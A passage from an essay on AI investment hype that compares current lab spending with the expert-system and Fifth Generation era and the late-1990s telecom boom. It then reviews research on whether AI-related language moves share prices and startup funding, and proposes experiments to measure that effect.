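To separate these causes, researchers could show two groups the same answers from the same model, one in a chat window and the other as the output of a form. Both groups would predict how well the model would do on tasks they had not seen, and the researchers would compare the predictions with its real scores. If the chat group overestimated the model by more, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis. The researchers could then repeat the test with slower or less confident answers to find out which feature mattered.

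Even a large effect would explain only part of the funding. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and they can see whether the work gets done. The chat window probably has more influence on voters, journalists and small investors, who mostly judge AI by talking to it.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Expert systems were the commercial AI of the 1980s. Programmers interviewed specialists and wrote the specialists' knowledge down as if-then rules. One of the most successful, XCON, checked and completed orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers, and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But the rules were expensive to keep up to date, and the programs failed on cases nobody had foreseen. The market for the special computers that ran many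 of these programs collapsed in 1987, once cheaper ordinary computers could run them.

Japan's government started its Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason logically and understand ordinary language. Other governments felt they had to respond, much as van Lente's theory would predict. Britain's Alvey programme cost about £350 million, and the US military spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative. By 1992 Japan had spent about $400 million and built working parallel computers, but hardly anyone wanted them because ordinary machines had improved faster. The government offered the software for free.

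In both episodes, as today, a product useful for narrow tasks or a rival's announcement made a much broader promise believable. The sums were much smaller then. Allowing for inflation, Anthropic spent about as much as the whole Fifth Generation budget every three weeks in the first half of 2026, counting only computing and infrastructure for future models. Sales also differ, with Anthropic and OpenAI together taking in about $27 billion in the third quarter. The technical difference may matter most. An expert system needed new rules for every subject, while one language model can work in many fields and has kept improving as labs spent more on it.

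### The telecoms boom

Telecoms companies had revenue during the boom of the late 1990s, as AI companies do now. WorldCom, one of the largest US telecoms companies, reported revenue of $39 billion for 2000. It went bankrupt in 2002 with about $41 billion of debt, after a major accounting fraud.

The telecom boom of the late 1990s also relied on a claim about exponential growth. Executives and officials often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. This was roughly true for a short time around 1995 and 1996, but in 1998 the researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated that traffic was doubling about once a year. By then companies were laying cable for the faster rate. They invested more than $500 billion in the five years after 1996, much of it borrowed. New equipment also let each fibre carry far more data, and estimates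 from the early 2000s suggested that only about 5% of the fibre was in use.

METR's estimate that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024 also comes from a short and unusually fast period, so extending it for years would risk the same mistake. But METR publishes its measurements, and its longer trend is still steep.

Today's data centres are also used much more heavily than the fibre was. Anthropic ran short of compute in 2026 and had to buy more at high prices. But labs use a large share of their compute to develop future models, and that demand could disappear if investors lose confidence.

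Many investors who correctly expected the internet to transform business still lost money in the dot-com crash. Companies later used the fibre-optic cable left over from the boom cheaply for video and cloud computing. A similar crash in AI would leave less usable infrastructure, because chips go out of date much faster than cable.

### Whether talking about AI raises money

Research on the dot-com boom suggests that words alone can move share prices. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that in 1998 and 1999 switched to internet-related names, such as ones ending in ".com". The companies' shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and the gain was similar for companies that did little business online.

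Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, examined 721 US public companies outside the technology industry between 2016 and 2024. Li measured "AI talk" from executives' prepared remarks on earnings calls and "AI walk" from the share of employees whose job descriptions mentioned AI. When a company talked about AI more than usual, it was not more likely to increase its AI hiring over the next two years, although this link had existed before 2019.

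Li reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk was associated with a share price about 0.25 basis points higher over the three days around the call. For a $10 billion company, that is only $250,000 if the unit is correct, or $25 million if he meant percentage points. Companies that talked about AI without hiring did worse over the following nine to twelve months.

Li compared each company with itself over time and allowed for earnings surprises, which rules out some other explanations. But the result is still a correlation, because executives may talk more about AI when they have other good news. Li has better causal evidence about why they talk about AI. After ChatGPT came out, companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price increased their AI talk much more than companies whose chief executives had the least to gain, with little or no extra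 hiring.

Li's study provides little evidence about AGI because it leaves out technology companies and counts only remarks about AI work that a company was already doing itself, which excludes promises about the future. Counting words can also miss exaggeration. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of Chinese companies, notes that a firm can write cautiously but exaggerate in its slides and graphics.

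Studies of startups look directly at funding, but they don't isolate the effect of language either. The paper described in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (2026) used ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment. After the release, startups became more productive and moved faster through funding rounds if generative AI could do more of their work, as judged beforehand. This design is stronger because the startups could not have chosen their work with ChatGPT in mind, but investors may have been paying for the higher productivity. Cogliati (2025), in *AI as a Signal*, compares funding for AI startups and others around ChatGPT's release and the invention of the transformer in 2017. Both events changed what AI startups could build as well as how they sounded to investors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language either.

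In *Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?*, Sudarmaji (2026) found no funding premium for AI startups. Their latest funding round averaged about $115 million, compared with $118 million for other startups. However, the data look unreliable. Sudarmaji reports a sample of 1,156 AI startups, but the table of funding stages adds up to only 924. The table also includes almost as many companies that had gone public as companies at the earliest stage, although very few startups ever go public.

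None of these studies measures what happens when a company promises AGI. Frontier labs are too few, and differ in too many other ways, for a statistical comparison. Researchers could instead show several hundred professional investors a pitch for a company with the same products and revenue, and randomly vary whether it promises AGI or just better office software. The difference in the investors' offers would measure the effect of the promise, though only on investors who knew they weren't spending real money.
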